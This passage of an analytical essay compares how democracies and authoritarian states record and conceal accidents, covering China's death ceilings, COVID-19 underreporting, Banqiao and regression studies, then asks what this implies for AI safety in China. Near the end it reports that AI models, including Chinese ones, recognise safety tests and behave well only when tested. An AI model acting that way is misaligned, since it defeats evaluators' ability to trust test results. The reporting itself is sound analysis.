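American institutions corrected these failures only after people had died. If the first 737 MAX crash counts as the warning, correction took more than four months, and a second crash killed another 157 people in that time. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Congress obtained and published Boeing's internal emails, and in 2020 it passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over certification. Victims' families sued, and in November 2025 a Chicago jury ordered Boeing to pay more than $28 million to the family of one passenger. Zhang Hai, whose father died of COVID-19 in Wuhan, tried to sue the local authorities for concealing the outbreak, but Chinese courts refused to hear the case.

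Boeing's misconduct was disclosed much more fully than it was punished. The company admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The only employee to stand trial was acquitted, whereas China would probably have jailed somebody. A judge dismissed the criminal case against the company in November 2025 at the government's request.

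Whistle-blowers in democracies also suffer for speaking out. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him and he left the company, but the police never called him in to retract his warning. That difference matters to a nurse, a miner or an engineer at an AI company who is deciding whether to speak. It did not protect Challenger's crew, because the people who heard Boisjoly's warning the night before the launch could overrule him in private.

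## Missing and falsified accident figures

Hidden accidents are also missing from national statistics, so official figures make the states that hide the most look safer than they are. Correcting for this can reverse a ranking. In 2005 China reported 98,738 road deaths, or about 7.6 per 100,000 people, roughly half the American rate of about 15 (Fisman and Wang 2017, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*). If officials counted only 40% of deaths, China's true rate was 19 (7.6 ÷ 0.4), and the United States was safer. The ranking changes once China misses about half its road deaths, which is quite plausible. For 2010, the World Health Organization estimated about 276,000 road deaths in China, roughly four times the police figure.

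Concealment can also make a state look worse on some measures. Suppose a country has 100 accidents that kill one person each and one that kills 50, for an average of about 1.5 deaths per accident. If officials hide all the small ones, the average rises to 50, and the country's accidents seem rare but very deadly.

### China's death ceilings

In 2004, China began setting yearly limits on accidental deaths in each province, known as death ceilings. Coal mines, roads, fires, railways and several other categories had separate ceilings, and leaders who exceeded them risked losing a promotion. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published the provinces' quarterly totals alongside their ceilings. Between 2005 and 2012, reported deaths fell by about 45%.

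Fisman and Wang tested these figures by dividing each province's reported deaths by its ceiling in each of eight categories. Accidents depend heavily on chance, so about as many provinces should finish the year just above their ceiling as just below it.

In every category, far fewer provinces finished just above the limit than just below it. For all accidental deaths combined, a drop this sharp would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The figures for the first nine months of the year mostly showed no such drop, so it appeared in the final quarter, when officials could see how close they were to the limit. The drop was smallest for fires and for accidents with at least three deaths, which are harder to conceal or relabel.

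Officials could have prevented some deaths late in the year by closing dangerous mines. But nearly 80% of the deaths were on the roads, and no government can control the number of car crashes that precisely.

Relabelling deaths was easier. A road death counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days, so officials had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day. Officials also disagreed about which deaths counted as workplace accidents. In 2007 the national safety agency issued a note saying that deaths at unlicensed companies should count, but the note had no legal force. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling*, a 2017 interview published by the American Economic Association, Fisman said the study claimed only that officials had found some way to adjust the numbers, not that deaths went unreported.

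Some provinces also applied the limits to local officials through "no safety, no promotion" rules. Guangdong adopted them first, in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provinces had them by June 2015. Provinces without the rules exceeded a given limit about 19% of the time. Fisman and Wang estimated that the rules lowered this by about ten percentage points, though the evidence was weak. Among provinces that met their limits, results were almost the same with and without the rules. This suggests the rules mainly encouraged officials to get under the limit. They may also have given provincial and local officials a shared interest in falsifying the count.

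Provinces had a reason not to report too few deaths, because a low total one year led to a lower death ceiling the next. Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials invented deaths to avoid a lower ceiling.

This does not prove that the whole decline was false. A province 3% above its ceiling could get just below it by hiding only about 3% of its deaths, so last-minute adjustments alone cannot explain a 45% fall. But the test would miss a province that hid the same share of deaths all year. Fisman and Wang had no independent count of deaths, and they accept that safety may also have improved.

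*Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu 2023) uses records of 13,350 accidents between July 2000 and December 2005 to compare provinces affected by the ceilings with a control group. After 2004, reported deaths outside road traffic fell by roughly 40% to 55% relative to the control group, while road deaths showed no clear change. In most of Liu's estimates, two-death accidents became less common. They should have become more common if officials had only been reporting three-death accidents as two-death ones to avoid the "severe" category. The decrease fits either safer workplaces or officials hiding whole accidents.

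### COVID-19 deaths

The COVID-19 pandemic allows a much broader test, because nearly every government reported deaths from the same disease at the same time. Researchers can compare these reports with excess mortality, which is calculated from all deaths, including those where a doctor left COVID-19 off the death certificate.

In *The politics of COVID-19*, Landman and Smallman-Raynor (2023) studied 155 countries from January 2020 to December 2021. They found that more democratic countries reported higher death rates, but they found no discernible difference between democracies and autocracies in excess mortality.

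*Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) defines underreporting as excess deaths minus reported COVID-19 deaths, using The Economist's estimates up to 26 September 2021. Adding the paper's averages for reported and unreported deaths reverses the ranking based on reported deaths alone.

| Average deaths per 100,000 people | 91 more democratic countries | 81 more autocratic countries |
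|---|---|---|
| Reported | 116 | 39 |
| Unreported | 51 | 152 |
| Total | 167 | 191 |

Across countries, democracy was only weakly correlated with excess mortality (-0.11), but much more strongly with underreporting (-0.49). The Economist estimated deaths in many countries without good records using a model that included measures of democracy, which could have affected this comparison.

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, avoided part of this problem by concentrating on 93 countries that published their total deaths from March 2020 to December 2021. After adjusting for age, income, vaccination, reported infections, restrictions and the quality of government, they found that the gap between excess deaths and reported Covid-19 deaths was larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones, by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people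 a month. The pattern was similar but smaller in 158 countries, though it was no longer statistically significant when they measured democracy with Polity scores.

#### Why autocracies reported fewer deaths

*Political regime and COVID 19 death rate* (Cassan and Van Steenvoort, 2021) gives three possible explanations for why autocracies reported lower death rates. They might have controlled the virus better, falsified their figures, or differed in other ways, such as having younger populations and doing less testing.

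Cassan and Van Steenvoort followed reported deaths in 137 countries for the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. By the end of that year, the reported death rate in democracies was 3.7 times as high as in autocracies. Differences such as age, income and hospital beds explained almost all of the early gap but not the later one, and lockdown policies explained little. They attributed the remaining gap to falsification and estimated that it hid about 400,000 deaths. That estimate is weak evidence, because they treated everything their model could not explain as concealment.

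Excess mortality is better evidence, but it does not prove deliberate underreporting either. It includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it understates COVID-19 deaths if lockdowns prevented deaths from influenza and traffic. *Voice, Accountability, and the COVID-19 Death Count* reports that France had 15% fewer excess deaths than reported COVID-19 deaths in 2020, while Russia had 6.25 times as many excess deaths as reported ones.

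Poor records can also produce a gap between official and actual deaths. Peru, a democracy, at first counted COVID-19 deaths only among people who had tested positive, and it had too few tests. When it broadened its definition in 2021, its toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764, close to the estimate of excess deaths. The gap in Belarus is harder to explain this way. The government had stopped publishing total deaths, and passport records obtained by hackers suggested that excess deaths were about 14 times the official COVID-19 toll.

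Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, estimate that 45% to 55% of governments in 134 countries misreported deaths in 2020 and 2021. The countries reported 5.08 million COVID-19 deaths, compared with an estimated 12.47 million actual deaths. Karlinsky and Shayo conclude that poor records explain only a small part of the misreporting. It was worse where governments faced fewer constraints, but also in countries that held elections during the period. According to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*, they acknowledged that some officials may have recorded a COVID-19 death only when they were certain of the cause, without meaning to deceive anyone.

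Some researchers check reported figures for signs that they were made up. Benford's law predicts that in many sets of figures about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up numbers often fail to reproduce this pattern. But the law works only for figures that cover a very wide range, as Neumayer and Plümper explain. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021, so the test is not much use on its figures. Its daily count was suspicious because it stayed so low and steady.

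### The Banqiao dam, 1975

Over three days in August 1975, the remains of a typhoon dropped more than a metre of rain on parts of Henan province in central China. Early on 8 August the Banqiao dam burst. Dozens of other dams failed in the same storm, and the floods swept away whole villages. The hydrologist Chen Xing had reportedly recommended 12 sluice gates for Banqiao, but the builders installed five.

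The Chinese government kept the scale of the 1975 Banqiao dam disaster secret, and few people abroad knew about it until Human Rights Watch described it in a 1995 report. China treated death tolls from natural disasters as state secrets until 2005.

Estimates of the Banqiao death toll still range from 26,000 to about 230,000. The lower figure is an official count of people killed by the flood itself, though other accounts put those deaths at about 85,000. Perhaps another 145,000 people died of disease and hunger afterwards, which would make the total 171,000 or 230,000, depending on the flood count. Either total exceeds the number of deaths that the Emergency Events Database recorded for all technological disasters from 2000 to 2021. A comparison of accident deaths under different regimes therefore depends heavily on whether it includes Banqiao and which estimate it uses.

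Democracies can also end up without a reliable death toll. The 1979 failure of the Machhu dam in the Indian state of Gujarat killed between 1,800 and 25,000 people, and the state government shut down its own inquiry. But Indians knew about the disaster at once, and newspapers could report it.

### Underreporting in democracies

American statistics on workplace injuries come largely from employers, who may face higher insurance costs and more inspections if they report many injuries. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared the federal figures for Michigan from 1999 to 2001 with other records, such as workers' compensation claims. They concluded in 2006 that the federal system missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Laboratories have a similar reason not to report accidents where reporting is voluntary.

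Deaths at work are harder to miss than injuries. Since 1992 the United States has counted deaths separately, using death certificates, compensation claims and news reports. Comparing injuries between the United States and an authoritarian state would therefore be much less reliable than comparing deaths, even if the authoritarian state reported its figures honestly.

American officials have also manipulated death counts. Fisman compared China's relabelled deaths to press reports that Chicago police, under pressure to reduce murders, had reclassified some homicides as natural deaths. In January 2021, less than a year after the first COVID-19 deaths in New York, the state's attorney general, an elected official with the power to investigate, found that the health department had undercounted COVID-19 deaths among nursing home residents by as much as half, largely because it left out residents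 who died in hospital. Her finding forced the department to add more than 3,800 deaths the same day.

### Figures that are hard to falsify

Airliner losses are among the most reliable accident figures, and they are much harder to hide than losses of military aircraft. Passengers' families, foreign manufacturers and insurers all find out when an airliner is missing. China could withhold the cause of the MU5735 crash, but it could not have hidden that the plane crashed.

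Radiation crosses borders, so a government cannot control every reading. Sweden, for example, detected radiation from Chernobyl. Other countries can use such readings to detect a release and help locate it, but not to determine how many people it harmed.

Satellite images can show a burnt factory or a new crater, but not how many people died inside a mine. Researchers have also used satellite data to check official statistics. The economist Luis Martínez compared reported economic growth with the brightness of countries' lights at night and estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%.

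Excess mortality works well for a pandemic, provided the government publishes honest totals for all deaths. Turkey stopped publishing its totals during the pandemic. The method can't detect deaths from most industrial accidents. About ten million people die in China each year, so 5,800 hidden coal mine deaths would raise the total by less than 0.1%. For mines and factories, the number of very large accidents is a better check, as it was for Chinese coal.

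## Regime type, wealth and state capacity compared statistically

Missing and falsified figures also weaken studies that compare many countries at once. But with data on a hundred countries, researchers can estimate whether democracies are safer than authoritarian states that are about as rich, which they cannot do by comparing pairs of accidents. They usually use regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while other factors, called controls, stay the same.

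Only a few regression studies cover technological accidents, and most of those test corruption or economic policy instead of democracy. Researchers have tested democracy more often on natural disasters and epidemics, but how a government copes with a flood is only indirect evidence of how safely it would run a chemical plant.

### Wealth as a cause and as a result

Rich countries are mostly democracies, which makes it hard to separate the effects of wealth from those of regime type. Suppose the world has 100 democracies and 100 authoritarian states, and that rich countries have one serious accident a year and poor countries have four, whatever their form of government. Democracies would then have fewer accidents on average because more of them are rich.

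| | Democracies | Authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|
| Rich (1 accident a year) | 80 | 20 |
| Poor (4 accidents a year) | 20 | 80 |
| Average accidents a year | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Authoritarian states have more than twice as many accidents as democracies on average, but only because more of them are poor. The difference disappears when researchers compare rich democracies with rich authoritarian states and poor democracies with poor authoritarian states. Wealth is a confounder, so the comparison should control for it.

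Now suppose instead that every country started poor, and that democracy made 80% of countries rich while authoritarian rule made only 20% rich. The table would look exactly the same. But in this case a country that became a democracy would probably grow richer and buy safer equipment, so it could eventually expect 1.6 accidents a year instead of 3.4, and controlling for wealth would hide that whole benefit.

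If voters and reporters reduce bribery, and less bribery makes factories safer, then controlling for corruption also removes part of democracy's effect on safety from the estimate.

The choice of controls makes a large difference to the estimated effect of democracy. In *Gimme Shelter*, Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) studied natural disasters in 125 countries, where democracy and income had a correlation of 0.70 (1 would be perfect). Each extra point on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with 36% fewer people affected per disaster. (The paper mistakenly gives 56.5%, but its estimate of -0.448 implies a fall of 1 − e^(-0.448), or 36%.) After they controlled for income, population, the frequency of disasters and the quality of government, the figure was 13%, and the evidence for any effect was weak.

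Democracy probably makes countries somewhat richer. *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021) cites research that links democracy to faster growth. But Ahlbom and Povitkina estimate that a country that became 20% richer would have only about 12% fewer people affected per disaster, while a country ten times as rich would have 81% fewer. Tenfold differences in income are common, and democracy is unlikely to explain more than a small part of them. Most of the wealth gap is therefore probably a confounder rather than an effect of democracy, and simple comparisons between democracies and authoritarian states make democracy look more protective than it is.

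### Democracy and technological accidents

The broadest study of technological disasters, Tselios and Tompkins's *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, found no clear benefit from democracy. It used data on 224 countries from 1960 to 2016 and measured whether a country had at least one disaster in a given year that was large enough for the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), so it tests the claim that authoritarian states have more accidents.

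The study's closest measure of democracy was the World Bank's "voice and accountability" score, which covers elections, free expression and a free press and runs from about -2.5 to 2.5. It was available only from 1996. After controls for income, economic growth and population density, a score one point higher was associated with about 50% higher odds of a technological disaster, but this result was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. Better control of corruption was also associated with higher, not lower, odds, and that estimate was not significant either.

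When Tselios and Tompkins counted natural and technological disasters together, one extra point of voice and accountability was associated with nearly double the odds of a disaster, a statistically significant result. Democracy doesn't cause earthquakes, so the association probably arises because a free press gets more disasters into the database. Tselios and Tompkins themselves suspected a problem with the data. The same reporting bias could hide a real reduction in technological accidents under democracy.

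The method had other weaknesses. It compared each country only with itself in other years, which removed the effects of geography and other fixed traits but also excluded countries that had a disaster every year or never had one. It also counted a year with one bus crash the same as a year with fifty. Even wealth had no consistent effect on technological disasters. Most versions of the model linked higher income to fewer disasters, often without clear evidence, while others linked it to more. This is not surprising, since a country that gets richer can afford better safety equipment but also builds more factories and travels more.

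The best evidence that democracies have better accident records comes from roads. *Road safety determinants* (Albalate del Sol and Yarygina, 2015) covers 138 countries between 1975 and 2009. It scores each country from 1 to 7 for how competitive its elections for national leader were. It controls for income, growth, the road network, the number of vehicles per kilometre of road, the share of old people and how concentrated the population was in the largest city.

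Each step up the democracy scale was associated with 3% to 4% fewer road deaths and 5% to 7% fewer accidents causing injury. Over the whole scale, that amounts to 17% to 24% fewer deaths and 27% to 37% fewer accidents. The accident figures measure how often accidents happen, while deaths also depend on how much harm each accident does. Authoritarian states probably hide more of their road deaths than democracies do, so the true advantage of democracy could be larger.

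These findings call for caution because only about a quarter of the possible country-years had complete data, and Albalate del Sol and Yarygina had no measure of traffic laws or how strictly police enforced them. They found that the benefits of democratisation appeared after about four years and were greatest in the sixth, but they estimated this timing using only countries that were already democracies, so the estimate does not compare a country with its own authoritarian past.

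Income is also hard to control for when comparing road deaths. Earlier research found that road deaths rise with income until about $15,000 per person, as more people buy cars, and then fall. An adjustment that assumes deaths only rise or only fall with income could be badly wrong for a middle-income country such as China.

Road safety is also a poor model for the safety of a reactor or a submarine. Millions of drivers make their own decisions, and the government mostly builds roads, polices them and runs hospitals, whereas a reactor's safety depends on one organisation and its regulator.

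### Corruption and economic policy

The evidence that corruption makes accidents more frequent is stronger than the evidence about democracy. Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, counted the technological disasters listed in EM-DAT for 98 countries between 1984 and 2008. The less corrupt countries averaged 1.17 disasters a year and the more corrupt ones 2.58.

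Yamamura proposed two ways corruption could cause accidents. Officials might sell licences to pilots, drivers or companies that could not pass an honest test. They might also favour large new construction projects over routine maintenance because the projects offer more opportunities for bribes.

Yamamura then controlled for income, population, trade, government size, industry's share of the economy and fixed differences between countries. A one-point improvement on a six-point corruption scale was associated with about 9% fewer disasters. The figure was about 19% with a World Bank corruption measure converted to the same scale.

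Corrupt countries may differ in other ways that cause accidents, so Yamamura also tried to isolate the effect of corruption by predicting corruption levels from each country's legal tradition and share of Catholics. The resulting estimates were that a one-point improvement prevented between 56% and 92% of disasters, which is too many to be believable. The method works only if legal tradition and religion affect accidents solely through corruption, but legal tradition could also affect safety by making it easier or harder for victims to sue.

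Yamamura's study has no measure of democracy and relies on controls for fixed differences between countries to account for it. These controls work for China, whose regime stayed authoritarian throughout, but not for South Korea or Indonesia, which became democracies during the period. Some of the apparent effect of corruption could therefore be due to democratisation.

*Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) reports that countries with many road deaths also tend to have many deaths at work and less safe airlines. Corruption and education each helped to predict how accident-prone a country was. Democracy could still matter indirectly, if it leads to less corruption or better schools.

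Economic policy is another possible confounder. *Dying for Globalization?* (Blanton and Peksen, 2017) studied 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found that major industrial accidents were more likely in countries with closer ties to the world economy. Accidents were more strongly linked to policies such as removing barriers to trade and investment than to trade and investment themselves. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* (Blanton and Peksen, 2018) found a similar link between accidents and business-friendly regulation in 127 countries from 1981 to 2011.

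Both studies concern the frequency of accidents, and both explain it by governments letting companies break safety rules to compete for business. Governments of any type can do this, and China opened its economy without free elections. But much of Eastern Europe adopted markets and elections at about the same time, so a study that ignored economic policy could attribute to democracy accidents that followed deregulation. The evidence on trade is mixed, however. In Yamamura's data, more trade was associated with more disasters in one analysis, but with fewer in another that adjusted for changes affecting all countries in the same year.

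### Deaths per industrial accident

In *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, Beck (2016) tested whether accidents do more harm in poorer countries, using 105 major industrial accidents from 1971 to 2010 that each killed at least five people. Beck divided countries into "developed" and "industrialising" by the size of their economies and the share of workers in industry.

Three disasters dominate the early averages for industrialising countries: the 1975 dam failures in Henan, Bhopal and Chernobyl. The last column leaves them out.

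| Period | Deaths per accident, developed | Deaths per accident, industrialising | Industrialising, without the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1980 | 38 | 17,141 | 46 |
| 1981–1990 | 37 | 1,552 | 156 |
| 1991–2000 | 27 | 139 | 139 |
| 2001–2010 | 24 | 107 | 107 |

In the two most recent decades, accidents in industrialising countries killed four to five times as many people on average. The gap for the 1970s almost disappears if the Henan dam failures are excluded, although Beck warns that records from that decade are less reliable. Beck did not control for the type of accident or the size of the plant. Smaller accidents in poor countries may also be missing from the data, which would raise those countries' average deaths per accident.

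Poverty plausibly explains much of this gap. Poor people often live beside factories and pipelines because they cannot afford homes elsewhere, and nearby hospitals may be unable to treat so many victims. Beck cites an official count of 508 deaths after a pipeline exploded near a shantytown in Brazil in 1984. The research Beck builds on also lists weak democratic institutions as a cause, but the data do not test that because democratic India is in the same group as China and the Soviet Union.

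### Natural disasters and epidemics

Natural disasters allow a better test of whether authoritarian states suffer more harm from events of similar size, because governments do not cause hazards such as earthquakes. But natural disasters provide no evidence about how often a government's own machines fail.

The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them. According to Ahlbom and Povitkina, he also found significantly higher death tolls in less democratic countries, and lower ones where governments were more effective and less corrupt.

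The 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China, shows how an authoritarian state can respond energetically after failing to prepare. About 70,000 people died. Yamamura cites reports that 7,000 classrooms collapsed and killed nearly 10,000 children, and that local officials offered parents money to stop complaining about how the schools had been built. Chinese news coverage focused on the rescue and portrayed the army and senior officials as heroes.

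*Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test by researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and three universities. They used satellite data on more than 2,000 floods between 2000 and 2018, with estimates of each flood's severity and how many people lived in its path. Their model took economic development into account, and they checked it by using it to predict deaths in floods it had not been fitted to.

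By one calculation, average flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country had New Zealand's levels of democracy, institutional quality and peace. Because the calculation changes all three at once, it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from democracy. Armed violence was a robust predictor of flood deaths, and a civil war can wreck flood defences under any kind of government. In Libya, where flooding killed more than 10,000 people in 2023, years of conflict had left the dams badly maintained.

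Vesco and colleagues credit "capable and accountable institutions" for the large fall in flood deaths in Bangladesh, where millions of people evacuated before Cyclone Amphan in 2020. Bangladesh fits this explanation poorly, because V-Dem did not class it as a democracy that year, and Ahlbom and Povitkina rate the quality of its government at only about 3 out of 10. A country with weak administration can evidently run a good warning system if it makes that a priority.

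The largest estimated benefit of democracy is fewer deaths in epidemics. McMann and Tisch compared EM-DAT's records of 1,490 epidemics from 1900 to 2019, which exclude COVID-19, with V-Dem's democracy scores for the year before each epidemic began. They estimated that, other things being equal, deaths were about 70% lower in the most democratic countries than in the most authoritarian ones. They considered many possible confounders, including wealth, state capacity, health spending, corruption and population age.

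Most countries in the data had only a few epidemics, so McMann and Tisch could not reliably compare each country with itself over time. Some unmeasured difference between countries, such as a long tradition of public health work, could therefore explain part of the gap. About 59% of the epidemics occurred in sub-Saharan Africa. An outbreak that a government stopped early enough would not appear in the data. But authoritarian governments may have hidden many deaths, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one.

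McMann and Tisch attribute the benefit to free and fair elections and to legislatures and courts that can restrain leaders. They did not expect freedom of expression to help on balance, because people can use it to spread false information or organise against health measures. The usual explanation of industrial accidents, by contrast, gives journalists a central part. The concern about false information applies less to these accidents, since rumours are much more likely to undermine a vaccination campaign than to cause a boiler explosion.

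### When democracy depends on state capacity

Voters may demand flood shelters from a government that is too corrupt or disorganised to build them. Ahlbom and Povitkina therefore tested whether the benefit of democracy depends on the quality of government. They measured quality on a ten-point scale that combines corruption, law and order, and bureaucratic competence. This measure is close to what state capacity means here.

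In their model, one extra point of democracy changes the logarithm of the number of people affected per disaster by

0.471 − 0.106 × quality of government.

The effect changes sign at a quality of about 4.4.

| Quality of government (0 to 10) | Change in people affected for each extra point of democracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | +30% |
| 4 | +5% |
| 6 | −15% |
| 8 | −31% |

More democracy was clearly associated with fewer people affected only where quality was above about 6, roughly Poland's level. Below about 3, it was associated with more people affected. Around 70% of the observations fell between these levels, where democracy had no clear effect.

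Ahlbom and Povitkina suggest that authoritarian rulers of badly run countries may provide stronger emergency help to protect their legitimacy, but differences in counting are at least as likely an explanation. EM-DAT counts people as affected if they needed urgent help, and a country with free newspapers may find more of them. They also found that among the most authoritarian and unequal countries, those with better government had more people affected. This may be because better government produced more complete records, since it is unlikely to have put more people in danger.

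The pattern appears only in comparisons between countries. Changes in democracy within a country over time had no clear effect, perhaps because institutions change slowly and shelters last for decades. The study therefore cannot show that a country would protect its people better if it became a democracy. The democracy score also includes equal access to health care and education, which could directly reduce the harm from a disaster. However, a different score that left out equality gave a similar result.

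It is uncertain whether the same pattern holds for factories and railways. The Bhopal disaster fits it, because India was a democracy but had too few qualified inspectors.

### Singapore, India and China

Singapore helps separate the effect of regime type from the effects of wealth and state capacity, because it is authoritarian but also rich and well run. Its workplace death rate fell from 4.9 per 100,000 workers in 2004 to about 1 in 2023, without a change of regime. This shows that an authoritarian state can make its workplaces very safe, but Singapore is a city-state with no coal mines or nuclear power stations, and few other authoritarian states are as rich and well run.

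Because so few authoritarian states are rich and well run, regressions that estimate how democracy affects safety among such countries depend on a handful of cases, and some studies lack even those. V-Dem's data did not cover Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait or Bahrain when Ahlbom and Povitkina did their research. They concluded that good government does not help authoritarian states protect people from disasters, but their analysis left out several of the countries most likely to contradict that conclusion. They repeated it with another democracy score, but the published version of that check covers only 126 countries, one more than before, so it can hardly have added the missing countries.

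India, by contrast, was a poor democracy with weak administration for most of the years in these studies, and its many accidents count against the idea that elections alone prevent them. But a high count is expected in a country with so many people and such an active press. In Yamamura's data, India, China and Nigeria each averaged more than ten technological disasters a year, far more than most countries. Regressions usually give every country the same weight, so Malta can influence the result as much as India. The result therefore describes the average country, which is very different from the country where the average person lives.

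Comparing India with China does not settle the question either. In 2019 their official coal death rates per tonne were similar, although China's income per head was about five times India's. If wealth were all that mattered, China's mines should have been much safer. India's democracy may have made up for some of its poverty, but a simpler explanation is that India mines more of its coal from open pits, which are safer than underground mines.

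Studies that compare each country with itself over time can estimate democracy's effect only from countries whose political systems changed. China's did not, so the steep fall in its coal deaths contributes almost nothing to those estimates. The studies instead attribute the fall to growing wealth or the passage of time, even though government decisions to close small mines and reorganise inspection were part of the cause.

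China's record also counts against the idea that each country has one general level of safety. Its airlines and high-speed trains have very good safety records, but its roads and coal mines have been much more dangerous than those of rich democracies, so an average of all four would be a poor guide to any one of them.

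## What accident records predict about an authoritarian state running powerful AI

China runs its airliners very safely but has run its coal mines much less safely, so it is hard to know which its AI laboratories would resemble. In their Foreign Affairs essay on Chinese AI, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expect the worse of these two records.

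Drexel and Kelley argue that Chinese censors erase disasters from public memory, so nobody can demand reform and companies keep taking risks. They add that officials hide bad news to protect their careers, and that the government is rushing to lead the world in AI by 2030. They list earlier rushes and cover-ups that ended badly. About 30 million people starved after Mao's Great Leap Forward, when officials concealed the first signs of famine. At least a million people caught HIV from contaminated blood in the 1990s. In 1996 a rocket hit a Chinese town during a push into commercial satellite launches.

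Drexel developed the argument in two later CNAS reports. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), he and Caleb Withers wrote of the "outsized likelihood" that an AI catastrophe would originate in China. By catastrophe they mean an event short of human extinction that needs the highest level of state response and causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage, because governments at first cannot manage it or manage it badly. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel wrote that, despite the government's regulations, China's deficient safety culture is probably a greater source of risk than any failure of diplomacy.

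The argument needs four premises:

- Authoritarian states have worse accident records than democracies of similar wealth.
- Suppressed warnings and haste are the main reasons.
- Warnings would be suppressed and work rushed in an AI programme too.
- Nothing about such a programme would make up for this.

### How well the record supports the argument

The evidence that authoritarian states have more accidents is mixed. Democracies have fewer road deaths than authoritarian states of similar income, but the broadest study of technological disasters found no clear benefit from democracy. The Wenzhou train crash was a poor example for Drexel and Kelley to choose. They wrote in 2023 that the reforms after the crash had done little for public safety, although China's high-speed trains had by then run for 12 years without another comparable disaster. They also described the wreckage as still underground,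 but investigators had soon moved it elsewhere to examine it.

The Great Leap Forward may be a useful comparison, although it does not belong in an accident record because it was a policy, not an accident. Mao set impossible targets and subordinates told him they were meeting them. The same could happen in a national AI drive with a fixed deadline.

Coal mining may be a worse guide to AI accidents than it seems, because much of the danger in Chinese mines came from local officials who profited from the mines they were supposed to inspect. An AI laboratory that Beijing funds and supervises directly might avoid that conflict of interest, but it could easily have another if the ministry inspecting the work had also promised the results.

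Democracies can rush too. Drexel and Kelley argue that countries trying to catch up in a technological race take more risks than the leader does. If so, a democracy that fell behind would also take more risks, which makes position in the race a confounder, like wealth. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage blames the competition itself, warning that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners and could lead to catastrophic accidents.

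The number of accidents a country should expect also depends on how many risky experiments it runs, not only on how dangerous each one is. Suppose an authoritarian state runs 100 risky AI experiments, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident, while a democracy runs 400, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each of the authoritarian state's experiments is twice as dangerous, but it should expect 0.2 accidents and the democracy 0.4. Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new capabilities. This makes it harder to defend their claim that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China" if that means China should expect the most accidents.

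### What would carry over to an AI laboratory

Like a miner or a reactor operator, an AI engineer who finds a problem has to decide whether to tell a superior. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that whistle-blowers in China have "essentially no protections" and rarely reach the public anyway. China's revised infectious diseases law now protects people who report suspected outbreaks, but it doesn't cover engineers who report concerns about an AI model.

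Officials may be more tempted to conceal accidents in AI than in other industries. An explosion leaves a crater, and foreign monitors can detect a radiation leak, but an AI failure may leave only a log file on the laboratory's own computers. If an official would lose two years' pay for reporting a failure and ten years' pay for being caught hiding it, hiding it costs less on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%.

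The authoritarian states in the accident record hid failures when they thought they could, and many AI failures would be easy to hide. This is probably the best reason to think the record applies to AI.

Other AI failures may go unnoticed even by the people responsible for finding them. Developers test a model by giving it a situation in which it could misbehave, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only because it is being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. One DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

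A free press cannot report a danger that nobody has noticed. In the invented example, a warning leads to action 51% of the time if each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, and 22% of the time if each succeeds 60% of the time. If engineers notice only a fifth of dangerous faults, the chances that a fault leads to action fall to about 10% and 4%. The better organisation still acts more than twice as often, but it fails to act on about nine dangers in ten, so regime type would matter less than the quality of the tests.

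Safety in coal mining and aviation also improved over many years as people learned from accidents. Chinese mines killed thousands of people a year while regulators worked out what to change, and airlines could learn from each crash. AI developers may not get so many chances. If one of the first serious AI failures is a catastrophe, even a country that learns well from accidents will have had few earlier ones to study.

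Small failures are already happening, however, so developers have near misses to study. How useful these are depends on whether developers look for them and tell others.

### What might make a priority project safer

China has run its most prestigious technologies with great care, but seemingly only after an embarrassing disaster. The Wenzhou train crash happened on a prestige project, after the railway ministry had spent years rushing to open new lines. China's leaders then had the money and a strong motive to prevent another crash, and an important AI project could get the same attention. But Chinese airlines also had foreign manufacturers and regulators checking the same aircraft, and a secret AI laboratory would have no such outside checks.

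Many Chinese models get outside scrutiny because their developers publish the weights, which anyone can download and test without permission from Beijing. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites research finding that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. Foreign engineers could not have examined Chernobyl's control rods so easily in 1985. But outsiders still cannot inspect models that developers keep to themselves, and weights that people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

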